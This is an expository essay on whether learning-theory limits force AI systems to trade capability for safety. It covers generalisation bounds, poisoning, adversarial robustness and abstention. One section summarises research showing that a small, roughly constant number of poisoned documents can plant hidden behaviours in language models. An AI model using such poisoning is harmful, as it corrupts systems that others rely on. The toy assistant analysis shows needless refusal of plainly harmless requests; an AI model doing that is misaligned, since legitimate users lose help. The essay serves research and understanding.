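# Does learning theory force a trade-off between capability and risk in AI?

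## What a limit from learning theory would mean

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies how well a program can generalise from examples. Some of its theorems guarantee roughly how good a learned rule will be, given a certain amount of data. Others set limits on how well any method can do with that amount. AI systems now mostly learn from data, so these limits interest people who worry about AI causing serious harm. If a theorem showed that any sufficiently capable learner must run a real chance of disaster, better training methods wouldn't help, and developers could make systems safer only by making them less useful. If the theorem depended on an assumption that developers could change, changing it would mean the theorem no longer applied.

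In this debate, capability is a numerical measure of how well a system does its intended tasks, such as the share of programming problems it solves. Risk is the probability or expected size of serious harm from the system's use. The dispute is over whether the mathematics of learning links the two.

### Learning as selection

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, treats learning as selection. A designer starts with a set of candidate rules, called the hypothesis class. A rule might be "flag any payment above 900 dollars" or a neural network with one particular setting of its weights. The learner scores the candidates on training data, which are examples with the right answers attached, and returns one that scores well. The designer wants to know the chosen rule's expected loss, which is its average error on new data, but can't observe it directly.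 Instead, the designer observes the rule's average error on the training data and hopes that the two are close.

Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. A large pool probably contains an excellent archer, but it also contains many poor ones, and with enough of them, one will hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. In a rich hypothesis class, a bad rule may likewise fit the training data by chance.

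Learning theorists and safety engineers use "risk" to mean different things. In learning theory, risk is expected loss, and "risk minimisation" is the search for a rule with low average error. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) contrasts this with the safety engineer's definition, the expected severity of harm, where an unwanted outcome counts as harm only if its severity passes some threshold. A theorem about risk in the statistical sense may therefore concern only minor errors, such as misread handwriting. It is clearer to use "expected loss" for average error and "risk" for harm.

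### What a guarantee looks like

A generalisation bound is a guarantee that performance on new data is close to performance on the training data. The simplest one covers a finite class. Take |H| rules and n training examples that come independently from the same source as all future cases, and score each error between 0 and 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class has an expected loss within

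√((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

of its average loss on the training data.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the formula for right-or-wrong errors. If a rule is fixed before looking at the data, its training error behaves like the share of heads in n coin flips. Hoeffding's inequality then caps the chance that the training error differs from the rule's true error by more than ε at 2e^(−2nε²). But the learner picks its rule after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every rule it might have picked. Adding up these chances over the whole class H gives at most 2|H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

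For example, suppose the class holds 2^100 rules (as many as a hundred yes/no switches can describe), n is 10,000, and δ is 0.05. Then ln|H| is 69.3 and ln(2/δ) is 3.7, so the gap is at most √(73.0/20,000), or about 0.06. If the chosen rule errs on 2% of the training examples, it errs on at most about 8% of new ones, with 95% confidence. It is a little surprising that 10,000 examples are enough for more than 10^30 rules, but the size of the class enters the bound only through its logarithm. Halving the gap, by contrast, takes four times the data.

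All of this depends on the future resembling the past. Seldin gives the example of a language model that is trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on tweets. The formula guarantees nothing under such a change, which learning theorists call distribution shift.

### Rich classes, and no free lunch

Most classes of interest are infinite, so ln|H| is useless for them, and theorists replace it with a measure of the class's richness. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three well-placed points into any pattern of yes and no, but they can't do this for any set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. Counting parameters can't replace this measure, because a class with one parameter can have an infinite VC dimension. Zhao gives the example "is sin(ax) positive?",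 where a is the only adjustable number and a fast enough wave can match any pattern on suitably chosen points.

When the VC dimension is a finite k, it takes over the role of ln|H| in the bound, give or take a logarithm. When it is infinite, no learner can succeed for every possible source of data. (For large neural networks, bounds of this kind are usually too loose to be informative.)

VC dimension is the right measure when examples arrive at random. If an adversary chooses them one at a time, the relevant measure is the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on any deterministic learner even though some rule in the class fits every answer. The two can differ greatly. Rules of the form "yes above some cutoff between 0 and 1" have VC dimension 1, and a learner with random data finds the cutoff quickly. But their Littlestone dimension is infinite. An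 adversary can keep presenting the midpoint of the interval that is still open and declare the learner's guess wrong, because some cutoff always remains consistent with the answers so far. It therefore matters a good deal for safety whether dangerous cases turn up by chance or because somebody is looking for them.

Both measures rest on the "no free lunch" result, which says that without some restriction on which rules could be true, data about seen cases carry no information about unseen ones. In Seldin's version, a learner predicts from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the learner sees n draws, and the class of rules contains every possible assignment of answers. Some rule fits the training data perfectly, but its predictions are no better than chance for the unseen students, who make up at least half of the total,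 so its expected loss is at least 1/4. The generalisation bound is consistent with this but uninformative, because with 2^(2n) rules the permitted gap is more than 0.8 however large n gets.

### A limit that no algorithm escapes

The birthday problem is a small impossibility result. The general form is a minimax lower bound, a proof that every algorithm, including those no one has invented yet, does no better than a certain level on some problem in a stated class. The usual way to prove such a bound is the two-point method, which *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) describes as finding two well-separated possibilities that generate nearly indistinguishable data.

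Suppose a system succeeds either 50% or 51% of the time, and an observer has to work out which from n independent attempts. Suppose also that some decision rule is right at least 99% of the time in either case. Then the rule outputs "51%" with probability at least 0.99 if the true rate is 51% and at most 0.01 if it is 50%, a difference of at least 0.98.

The data can't support a difference that big unless n is large. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. For a single attempt at 0.51 against 0.50, it is about 0.0002, and it adds up over independent attempts, so for n attempts it is about 0.0002n. By Pinsker's inequality, twice the squared difference in the probability of any event is at most the divergence. The difference here is 0.98, so 2 × 0.98² ≤ 0.0002n, and n has to be at least about 9,600.

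Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, works through the same argument and points out that it covers all decision rules at once. Nothing in it depended on how the rule works. (The lemma in Slivkins' text uses rougher constants and gives a floor of only 625 for this pair, but the floor grows in the same way, with one over the square of the gap.)

Even 10,000 attempts leave a substantial chance of error. A related inequality, which *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives and attributes to Le Cam, shows that the worst-case chance of error is at least ½(1 − d), where d is the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any single event. For 10,000 attempts, d is about 0.68, so every rule errs at least 16% of the time in one world or the other. The observer needs roughly 54,000 attempts to reach 99% reliability in both.

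Limits of this kind exist, and they apply even to algorithms that haven't been invented yet. But they hold only under two conditions, and the argument over AI risk depends largely on those conditions.

The bound concerns the worst problem in the class. An observer who ignores the data and always answers "51%" is right every time in one of the two worlds. Slivkins makes the same point about gambling machines, where a player who always pulls the first lever does perfectly whenever that lever is the best. No lower bound can hold for each problem separately, because for each problem some algorithm gets it right by luck. The proof doesn't show whether the hard problems in the class resemble the ones a real system will meet.

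The other condition is that the observer's information stays fixed. If the observer learns from some other source that the alternatives are 50% and 60%, the floor drops from 9,600 attempts to about 95. If someone who built the system tells the observer the answer, the floor drops to zero. The theorem still holds in both cases, but the observer has an easier problem to solve.

### The capability-risk frontier

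The capability-risk frontier is the highest capability attainable at each level of risk, given fixed amounts of data, other information and computation. The operating point is the capability and risk at which a developer actually runs a system.

Here is a toy case. An assistant receives 1,000 requests. It correctly recognises 950 of them as harmless. The other 50 look exactly alike to it, and of these 45 are harmless while 5 come from people who will use the answer to hurt someone. If the assistant answers everything, it serves 995 legitimate users and contributes to 5 harms. If it refuses the unclear 50, it serves 950 and contributes to none. By answering some of the unclear requests at random it can reach any point in between, and the frontier is the straight line

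legitimate users served = 950 + 9 × (harms).

The system gives up nine useful answers for each harm it avoids. A better algorithm could not improve this ratio, because it would have no information to tell the 50 cases apart.

A developer who changes how many unclear requests the assistant refuses moves along the frontier. A follow-up question that reliably separated the 45 harmless unclear requests from the 5 harmful ones would move the frontier, because the assistant could then serve 995 people with no harms. Many systems aren't on the frontier. For example, an assistant that refuses the 50 unclear requests and 100 plainly harmless ones serves 850 people with no harms, and a better algorithm could serve those 100 as well without causing any harm.

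"Safety costs capability" is therefore true when a system moves to lower risk along a sloping part of the frontier. It is false for a system that has room to improve, which can become safer without losing capability, and it can be false when new information arrives. People who disagree about the slogan are sometimes thinking of different kinds of change. Allowing more risk never removes an option, so the highest achievable capability can't fall as the risk limit rises. The definition doesn't determine how steep the frontier is at acceptable levels of risk, or how hard it is to shift.

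### Information, computation and cost

The obstacle in the toy case is a lack of information. The 50 requests look identical to the assistant, so even an infinitely fast computer could not tell them apart. A limit of computation is different, because the data do determine the answer but no feasible calculation extracts it, as with a strongly encrypted message. There can also be a limit of cost, where both the facts and the calculation are within reach but nobody wants to pay for them. For example, a member of staff could telephone all 50 users. Costs change with prices and budgets, and no theorem of learning theory determines them. The capability, time or money that safety uses up is usually called the alignment tax.

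Impossibility claims can concern different kinds of limit, and *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes several. One is that checking whether a system is safe is coNP-complete, which puts it in a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Another is that training for safety would need abundant examples of rare disasters, which can't exist. A third is that real-world safety rules contain more information than any feasible network can store. The paper is a single-author preprint, so these are best treated as claims rather than established results. Even if they all hold, they would call for different responses. The hardness result applies to the worst case, and Yao explicitly assumes that verification must cover every possible input. A developer who chooses a system that is easy to check may avoid this difficulty. Faster checking would not solve the scarcity of disaster examples,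 because that is a lack of information.

### Why a good average can hide a disaster

Most of the guarantees above concern averages, and harm often doesn't show up in an average. Suppose one system errs on 2% of requests, always trivially, while another errs on 1%, but one request in a million sets off a failure as harmful as ten million trivial mistakes. The second system makes half as many errors but does about 500 times as much harm per request on average (10.01 units against 0.02, where a trivial mistake counts as one unit).

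The training data will probably contain no requests of the fatal kind, since a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including at least one. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives an everyday example, in which a model of coffee quality has no chance of learning how good cheap coffees are because its data include none. The generalisation bound doesn't help either, since a gap of 0.06 is 60,000 times the frequency of the failure.

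Scoring errors by the harm they cause does not fix this, because the formula assumes losses between 0 and 1. If a single loss can reach ten million, the permitted gap grows by the same factor, to the equivalent of about 600,000 trivial mistakes per request, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Varshney adds that even a correct expected value can mislead when a system makes only a few consequential decisions, because the actual harm may then be much larger than the average. Ruling out such failures by testing takes far more than 10,000 trials, unless the tester knows where to look for them.

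The question is how much capability, if any, a powerful learning system must give up to lower the risk of rare and severe harm, and whether a developer can realistically obtain anything that would improve this trade-off. Some hold that the trade-off is unavoidable because the information needed for safety can't be obtained for the tasks that make AI valuable. Others hold that it disappears once the learner gets the right information, for instance by asking a trusted adviser before acting. Still others think we can learn very little about any particular system from theorems about worst cases, so the only way to find the trade-off is to measure it.

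## The view that safety must cost capability

The simplest argument for an unavoidable trade-off needs no learning theory. Imagine that a developer can look through every possible policy (a complete rule for what a system does in each situation) and pick the most capable. Now restrict the developer to safe policies. These are a subset of all policies, so the best of them can't beat the best policy overall. If Π is the set of all policies, S the set of safe ones and C(π) the capability of policy π, then

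max C(π) over S ≤ max C(π) over Π.

For any measure of capability and any definition of safety, the best safe policy is at most as capable as the best policy overall, but the two can be equally capable. Requiring safety reduces the maximum capability only if every policy that reaches the overall maximum is unsafe. Otherwise, the developer can choose a safe policy that reaches it.

### Does every safe agent have a more capable unsafe rival?

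In *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety*, David Johnston makes the stronger claim that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that pursues it safely, some other agent achieves more of the goal unsafely. He doesn't prove this, but he thinks someone could probably define the terms precisely, without straying far from their ordinary meaning, and show that the claim is true.

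There is a decent case for the view that safety must reduce capability. A sales agent that is allowed to lie has every option an honest one has, plus lying. An agent that learns by trial and error can try more things if it is allowed to try dangerous ones. Ruling out these extra options leaves capability intact only if none of them would ever help, which is unlikely for a broad goal in a complicated world. Money, computing power and influence over people are useful for most goals, and some ways of getting them are harmful.

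But the claim could be true even if safety required no loss of capability. Suppose a safe agent scores 90 out of 100, and the highest possible score is 95, which one safe agent and one unsafe agent both reach. The agent at 90 has a more capable unsafe rival, as Johnston claims, yet a developer can reach 95 safely. The claim implies a loss only if it covers the best safe agent, and "almost any" might exclude that agent. Even if the claim does cover it, it doesn't specify the size of the loss, which could be 0.01 points or 40.

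The loss of capability disappears when harm already counts as failure at the task. If a surgical robot's capability is the share of its patients who recover, killing a patient never raises its score. (This doesn't hold for harm to people outside the operating theatre, which the score doesn't count.) A developer can also create this situation by changing the score. For the assistant that can serve 995 legitimate users with 5 harms, or 950 with none, refusing the unclear requests gives the highest score if each user served adds one point and each harm subtracts more than nine. Score and safety then no longer conflict, but 45 fewer legitimate users get an answer. That loss is harder to see because the developer has included it in the definition of capability.

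One commenter on Johnston's post thought the main difficulty was a threshold: nearly every agent is safe up to some level of capability, and more and more agents are unsafe beyond it. If so, the capability-risk frontier stays near zero risk up to that level and begins to slope only past it. The argument about maxima doesn't show where that level is. It also compares perfect optima, and many real systems aren't on the frontier. Showing that safety substantially reduces capability requires deriving the size of the reduction from facts about data or tasks.

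### Learning from strangers

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) uses statistics to argue that securing a large model will require a significant loss of accuracy. A model is secure in this sense if it doesn't reveal what particular people wrote and malicious contributors can't steer it by poisoning the training data.

The argument starts with the source of the training data. English Wikipedia holds about 4 billion words. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that a billion people typing 300 words a day produce 10^15 words in a decade, about a hundred times as many as all books contain. Developers who want the most capable model therefore train on text from strangers. Some of that text is private, some is malicious, and the people who wrote it disagree about a great deal.

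The next step reduces training to a simpler problem, estimating an average. A neural network learns in small steps. At each one, the training program computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for each user, describing how that user's data would change the model's parameters. It then moves the parameters along the average of these vectors. In one textbook case, where the loss is the squared distance between the model and each user's vector, the best model is exactly the average. A method that could learn securely in every setting could therefore compute averages securely. If that is impossible, then no fully general secure learning method exists.

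The reduction shows only that some learning problems are at least as hard as secure averaging, and language modelling might not be one of them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues allow for this by calling secure training "unlikely" to be easier. They also cite a proof that poisoned data can do as much damage as poisoned vectors, but the proof covers linear and logistic regression under convexity assumptions that large neural networks don't satisfy.

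For privacy, they use a standard called differential privacy. Under it, removing any one user's data may change the probability of any training outcome only slightly. Let N be the number of users, d the number of parameters, and Δ the greatest length a user's vector can have. Then any private method has, on some input, an average squared error of at least about

σ × d × Δ² / (N² × (log 2d)⁴),

where σ grows as the privacy requirement gets stricter. A longer vector has more places in which to leak information, so the error rises with d. More users help, since each one then matters less to the average. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to be around √d. Ignoring σ and the logarithm, that makes the error d²/N², and they conclude that accuracy requires far more users than parameters. With trillions of parameters, no developer has that many.

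The conclusion is less certain than the formula. With a trillion parameters and a billion users, d²/N² is a million but Δ² is a trillion, so the error is a thousandth of Δ, the greatest vector length. The estimate also leaves out a logarithmic factor of about 640,000, and restoring it removes nearly all of the million unless σ is large. An error that is a small fraction of Δ could still matter, because when users disagree, their vectors mostly cancel, and the average needed for training may itself be very short.

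The proof for poisoning also uses the two-point method. Suppose 999 users send the number −Δ, one user sends +Δ, and exactly one of the thousand is malicious. The honest average is −Δ if the malicious user sent +Δ, and −Δ + 2Δ/999 if the malicious user sent −Δ. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so its answer must be off by at least Δ/999 in one of them. In general, with f malicious users out of N, no method can guarantee an error below fΔ/(N − f).

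El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with a trillion parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, where the squared error can't go below a million. Δ² is again a trillion, so the lower bound on the error is about a thousandth of Δ, which is roughly what one would expect when one user in a thousand is lying.

Another problem with reading this theorem as a trade-off is that the plain average is off by at most 2fΔ/N if the learner refuses vectors longer than Δ, even with no other defence. That is within a factor of two of the best possible guarantee, and the plain average is exactly right when nobody lies. So the theorem shows that every method shares a weakness, but not that a better-defended method must be less accurate. The privacy theorem does have the form of a trade-off, because a learner that ignores privacy can compute the average exactly.

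Both floors rise with Δ, which here measures how much users may differ. If honest users all sent nearly the same vector, a liar would stand out. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning can resist poisoning when the data are homogeneous, most users are honest and each supplies enough examples. They think homogeneous data are unrealistic for language, since honest people disagree, for example about who is the greatest tennis player ever. They also recommend certifying who supplies the data, which would lower f and therefore the floor.

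Later experiments suggest that the danger is in one respect greater than the averaging model predicts. In that model, if f stays fixed while N grows, the floor shrinks towards zero, so bigger training sets should be safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest was trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest, but a small and roughly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to plant a hidden behaviour in every model while leaving its other behaviour normal. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, cautions that it tested only simple, low-stakes behaviours. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives scaling exponents that differ between regimes, so the constant number may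 not carry over to every kind of poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) extends the concern from small sources such as Wikipedia to the broad web crawls that supply most training text.

These findings make poisoning look more serious, since good average performance can hide the planted behaviour, but they don't show that safety reduces capability. Deleting the poisoned documents would have made those models practically no less capable, if the developer had known which ones to delete. Capability is lost when a developer doesn't know and keeps only text from trusted sources, because that also throws away a great deal of useful text.

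### Accuracy against robustness

Image recognition offers a cleaner example of a trade-off. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it gets right even after the worst alteration within some limit. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which high ordinary accuracy rules out high robust accuracy, however much data the learner has.

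The classifier has to guess a label, plus or minus. It sees one strong clue, which agrees with the label with probability p, say 95%. It also sees a large number of weak clues, each a noisy number that tends to be very slightly positive for plus and very slightly negative for minus. A single weak clue is almost useless, but the average of all of them identifies the label more than 99% of the time. The adversary may shift every number a little. That is enough to reverse the weak clues and too little to disguise the strong one. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

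δp / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95 and 99% ordinary accuracy, this is 0.01 × 19, or 19%.

The number comes from cases where the clues conflict. In ordinary data the strong clue disagrees with the weak ones about 5% of the time, and the weak ones are nearly always right. A classifier that is 99% accurate can afford errors on only 1% of all cases, so it can side with the strong clue in at most a fifth of the conflicts. Then the adversary reverses the weak clues everywhere. Now 95% of cases are conflicts in which the strong clue is right, and the classifier still follows it only a fifth of the time. A fifth of 95% is 19%. (In the remaining 5% every clue points to the wrong answer.)

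The available information limits how robust a classifier can be at a given level of ordinary accuracy. At 96% ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 76%, while a classifier that uses only the strong clue gets 95% on both. Raising ordinary accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers robust accuracy by at least 76 points. But a developer who insists on robustness gives up less than five points of ordinary accuracy.

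Real tasks may differ from this one. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that standard image tasks do. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class, defined as the largest change in any one pixel, and compared it with the size of the alterations that researchers usually allow an adversary.

| Images | Usual alteration | Smallest distance between classes in the training set |
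| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

These figures leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. In every row the distance is at least three times the alteration. Yang and colleagues then prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. It assigns each image to the nearest class, and a change smaller than r can't bring an image closer to the wrong class than to the right one. The task of Tsipras and colleagues has no such gap, because the weak clues for plus and minus overlap. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects to the same example because, under a stricter definition, the altered inputs don't count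 as adversarial examples.

The reply is sound, but it proves only that a suitable classifier exists. Measuring the distance to each class requires knowing where every possible cat and every possible truck lies, which is what a learner is trying to find out. Yang and colleagues also point out that the full classes might lie closer together than the samples they measured.

Their trained networks still showed a large gap. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while the most robust of the standard methods gave 84.5% and 48.6%. On the house numbers, they added dropout to one robust method, randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Ordinary accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, so the network without dropout hadn't been on the frontier. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise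 attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. Even Tsipras and colleagues found that training against adversaries raised ordinary accuracy when examples were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits, though it lowered accuracy on the full datasets.

Whether an AI assistant faces this trade-off depends largely on how far apart harmful and harmless inputs are. Images of cats and trucks are far apart, but a toxicologist and a poisoner might type the same question word for word, and a classifier could not then separate the two inputs. The example of Tsipras and colleagues is closer to that situation than the image benchmarks are.

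### Are safe systems too rare to find?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao goes further and argues that training will essentially never reach a safe system. The geometric part of the argument is that safe networks have measure zero among all possible parameter settings. A line drawn on a square has measure zero because a dart thrown at random has no chance of landing exactly on it.

Yao gives each network a safety margin and calls the network safe if the margin is at least ε. To show that an unsafe network lies arbitrarily close to any safe one, Yao changes the safe network's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the margin. This works if the margin is exactly ε, but not if it is larger. If ε is 0.1 and the margin is 0.3, all sufficiently small changes leave the margin above 0.1, because Yao assumes that it varies continuously with the parameters. The network therefore sits inside a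 small ball of safe networks, and a ball has positive measure. Yao's simulation supports this. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372%) met its safety threshold. Safe policies were therefore rare, but a random search would find one in about 270 tries.

The set of perfectly safe policies could have measure zero even if the set of approximately safe policies does not. Yao tries to extend the measure-zero result from perfect to approximate safety. The proof requires every policy that meets a loose tolerance to also meet a strict one, but only the reverse holds in general.

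Even if safe policies are extremely rare, rarity alone doesn't prevent training from finding one when it has a signal to follow. Yao calculates that if only one Boolean function on m inputs is safe, a random function is safe with probability 2^(−2^m), but training doesn't pick functions at random. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so random guessing would label them all correctly with probability 10^(−50,000). Ordinary networks trained by Yang and colleagues reached 100.00% accuracy on these images. However, those networks had a correct label for every image, and a developer may have no such labels for disasters.

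Yao separately argues that a training path will miss the safe set, but takes as an axiom that almost every path starting outside the set never enters it. The justification is that a generic curve misses a sufficiently thin set. Training that penalises unsafe behaviour doesn't follow a generic curve. A ball rolling into a bowl gets arbitrarily close to the lowest point, although a randomly drawn curve would miss that point.

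The last step uses PAC-Bayes bounds, which *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) presents as an extension of the argument for finite classes to infinite ones. The analyst fixes a probability distribution P over rules before seeing the data, and the learner ends up with a distribution Q. In the classical form that *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2022) gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over n examples,

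expected loss ≤ training loss + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))).

The KL term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is infinite if Q gives any weight to a set of rules that P gives none. Yao reasons that P gives safe policies no weight, that finite data require a finite KL term, and that Q must therefore give safe policies no weight either. The expected harm would then stay above some fixed minimum.

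But the inequality still holds when the KL term is infinite. It then reads "expected loss ≤ infinity", which doesn't imply that the loss is high. For example, suppose we estimate a population's average height by the average of a sample. The estimate is a single number, and a smooth P gives every single number zero probability, so the KL term is infinite however large the sample is. The estimate still improves as the sample grows. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) shows that the KL term is infinite whenever an algorithm turns each dataset into one definite rule and the possible rules are spread continuously. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) cites a result of Livni and Moran that no learning method for cutoff rules on the whole numbers has an informative PAC-Bayes bound, even though these rules are easy to learn from random examples.

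Yao also assumes that every policy outside the safe set carries at least some minimum risk. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's continuity assumption, under which policies very close to a perfectly safe one should carry almost no risk.

Yao claims that in highly capable systems, changes that improve capability generally reduce safety. If true, this would create a direct trade-off. Yao briefly sketches an argument that capability comes from broad patterns, safety depends on sharp exceptions, and training on the patterns blurs the exceptions. This is plausible for some systems, but Yao doesn't calculate how often it happens or how large the effect is. Researchers could find out by training a system and tracking its capability and safety.

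## The view that more information removes the limits

The statistical limits described so far arise because the learner lacks some piece of information. If it knew which users were malicious, for example, it could ignore their data, and the lower bound on error that El-Mhamdi and colleagues derive for poisoning would disappear. On this view, a lower bound is mainly a reason to change the problem. A learner could ask a mentor before it acts, and developers could inspect its internals or require a formal proof of safety. Simpler changes could also be made to how the learner gets its examples, what goal it pursues and whether it has to answer at all.

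### How the learner gets its examples

Suppose a class contains 2^100 rules, one of them is always correct, and the training data have no errors. If the examples are drawn at random, the generalisation bound applies only to future cases from the same source.

Online learning drops the assumption that the future resembles the past. Cases arrive one at a time, perhaps chosen by an adversary, and the learner sees the right answer after each guess. It can go with the majority of the rules that still fit the data. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of those rules, so the learner makes at most 100 mistakes, however long it runs. But this bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, so one could fall on the only decision that matters.

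In active learning, before the learner goes into use, it looks for cases on which the remaining rules give different answers and asks a person about them. If it can always find a case that splits the remaining rules evenly, it identifies the correct rule after 100 questions and makes no mistakes in use.

Some classes don't allow such questions. Suppose there are a million possible requests. One rule labels them all harmless, and for each request, another rule labels only that request harmful. If every request is harmless, each question eliminates only one wrong rule, so certainty takes a million questions. The hidden behaviours that Souly and colleagues planted in language models are a bit like this, because the models otherwise behaved normally. Questions hardly help when the candidate rules differ only on rare exceptions, though they help enormously when the rules differ on many cases.

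### Learning under a requirement

A designer can also include safety in the learner's goal. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, study a learner that minimises its expected loss on the main task while keeping a second expected loss, which could measure harm, below a set limit. A stricter requirement can apply the limit to each case instead of only on average.

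They call a class learnable under requirements if enough examples let the learner succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the source of the data. Success means that the learner comes within ε of the best performance of any rule that meets the requirements. It may exceed an average limit by at most ε, and it may break a case-by-case requirement on at most a share ε of cases. (*Everywhere Learning* (2026) uses much the same definition.) Chamon and Ribeiro's theorem is that a class is learnable in this sense exactly when it is learnable without any requirements. In both settings the number of examples has the form

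constant × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where d is the VC dimension of the class.

This works because a generalisation bound covers every rule in the class at once. The learner can apply it to both the main loss and harm, so any rule that looks good and safe on the samples is nearly as good and safe in reality. For 2^100 rules and 10,000 examples, the gap in the bound was 0.0604. Extending the same 95% guarantee to harm, measured on another 10,000 examples, raises the gap to 0.0607.

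Chamon and Ribeiro's theorem needs one repair, because they apply the limit to the sample with no slack. If the best safe rule is exactly at the limit, sampling noise will put it over the limit in about half of samples, and the learner may then have to choose a much worse one. Allowing a little slack on the sample fixes this, and the definition already permits a small violation.

The theorem puts an upper bound on the data needed for safety but not on the capability lost, because it compares the learner only with the best safe rule. Under a limit of zero harms, the toy assistant meets this standard by serving 950 of its 995 legitimate users. If the only safe rule were to refuse everything, a learner that refused everything would meet it too. The guarantee is also weak for rare harms. To rule out a failure that occurs once in a million requests, ε has to be below one in a million, and by the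 formula above, reducing it that far from 1% takes 100 million times as much data.

For neural networks, even finding a rule that meets the requirements can be hard. Chamon and Ribeiro propose a practical method that gives each requirement a weight. The learner minimises its loss plus the weight times any excess over the limit. The weight rises when the result exceeds the limit and falls when the result is below it. Under their assumptions, the final weight measures how much performance would improve if the limit were slightly looser. For the toy assistant, the final weight is nine users per harm, which is the slope of its capability-risk frontier, and finding that slope doesn't make the frontier flatter.

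Setting a penalty for each harm also doesn't always determine what the assistant should do. At a penalty of exactly nine, it scores the same whether it answers all 50 unclear requests or none (995 − 9 × 5 = 950). If the limit is two harms, it should answer 40% of them at random, but the penalty alone doesn't determine that share. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, analyse a general version of the problem, in which penalties determine only an average over several nearly optimal rules, and perhaps no single rule meets the limit. Under a further technical assumption, they show that if a certain property of the problem equals zero, the learner can meet the limit more and more closely as data accumulate. Otherwise, their guarantee allows a violation that more data doesn't remove. They also prove that for very rich classes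 of rules, no single sample size is enough for every source of data.

Chamon and Ribeiro's experiments are small, but their results are consistent with this view. A network that predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 changed its prediction for about 8% of test cases when the gender was reversed. When it was trained with a requirement against this, its predictions stayed the same for over 99% of cases. An image classifier that was 93.5% accurate on pictures of clothing misclassified every image after a small adversarial alteration. Adding a robustness requirement helped, but accuracy on unaltered images fell as the requirement got stricter.

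### Answering only when all the rules agree

So far the learner has had to answer every case. If it may abstain, and some rule in the class is always correct, it can avoid errors completely. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) analyse this kind of learner in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. The learner keeps every rule that fits the data so far and answers a new case only when all those rules agree. The correct rule is always among them, so their shared answer must be right.

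Suppose the correct rule is "yes above some cutoff between 0 and 1", the highest "no" in the data is at 0.42, and the lowest "yes" is at 0.45. A learner that abstains between those two points and answers everywhere else makes no errors, and if cases are spread evenly, it answers 97% of them. With n random examples, the interval shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) notes that no other learner that never errs can answer a larger share. If two rules both fit the data and disagree about a case, either could be correct, so any answer might be wrong.

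An adversary can still make the learner useless by always presenting the midpoint of the open interval. The learner then makes no mistakes but never answers. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and colleagues, 2011) studies learners that must be accurate whenever they answer, even if an adversary picks the cases. A learner can say "I don't know" and then see the answer, and its success is measured by how often it does this. With a finite class H of rules, each "I don't know" eliminates at least one rule, so the learner says it at most |H| − 1 times.

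That number can be very large. In the class with a million possible exceptions, the abstaining learner refuses each of the million requests the first time it sees it, because some surviving rule labels that request harmful. The majority learner answers every request and makes at most one mistake, but that mistake could be the disaster. Both learners are reasonable, and they differ in how they treat an exception that no data have ruled out. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes a general link with active learning: a learner can find the correct rule quickly by asking questions if and only if a learner that abstains whenever it could be wrong soon answers nearly everything.

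To never err, a learner also needs noise-free data and a class of rules that includes the correct one. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) shows that even when these requirements aren't met, a learner can, under certain conditions, match the best rule in its class on the cases it answers, while the share it refuses shrinks with more data. But that rule may not be very good, and the method involves a calculation that is often infeasible.

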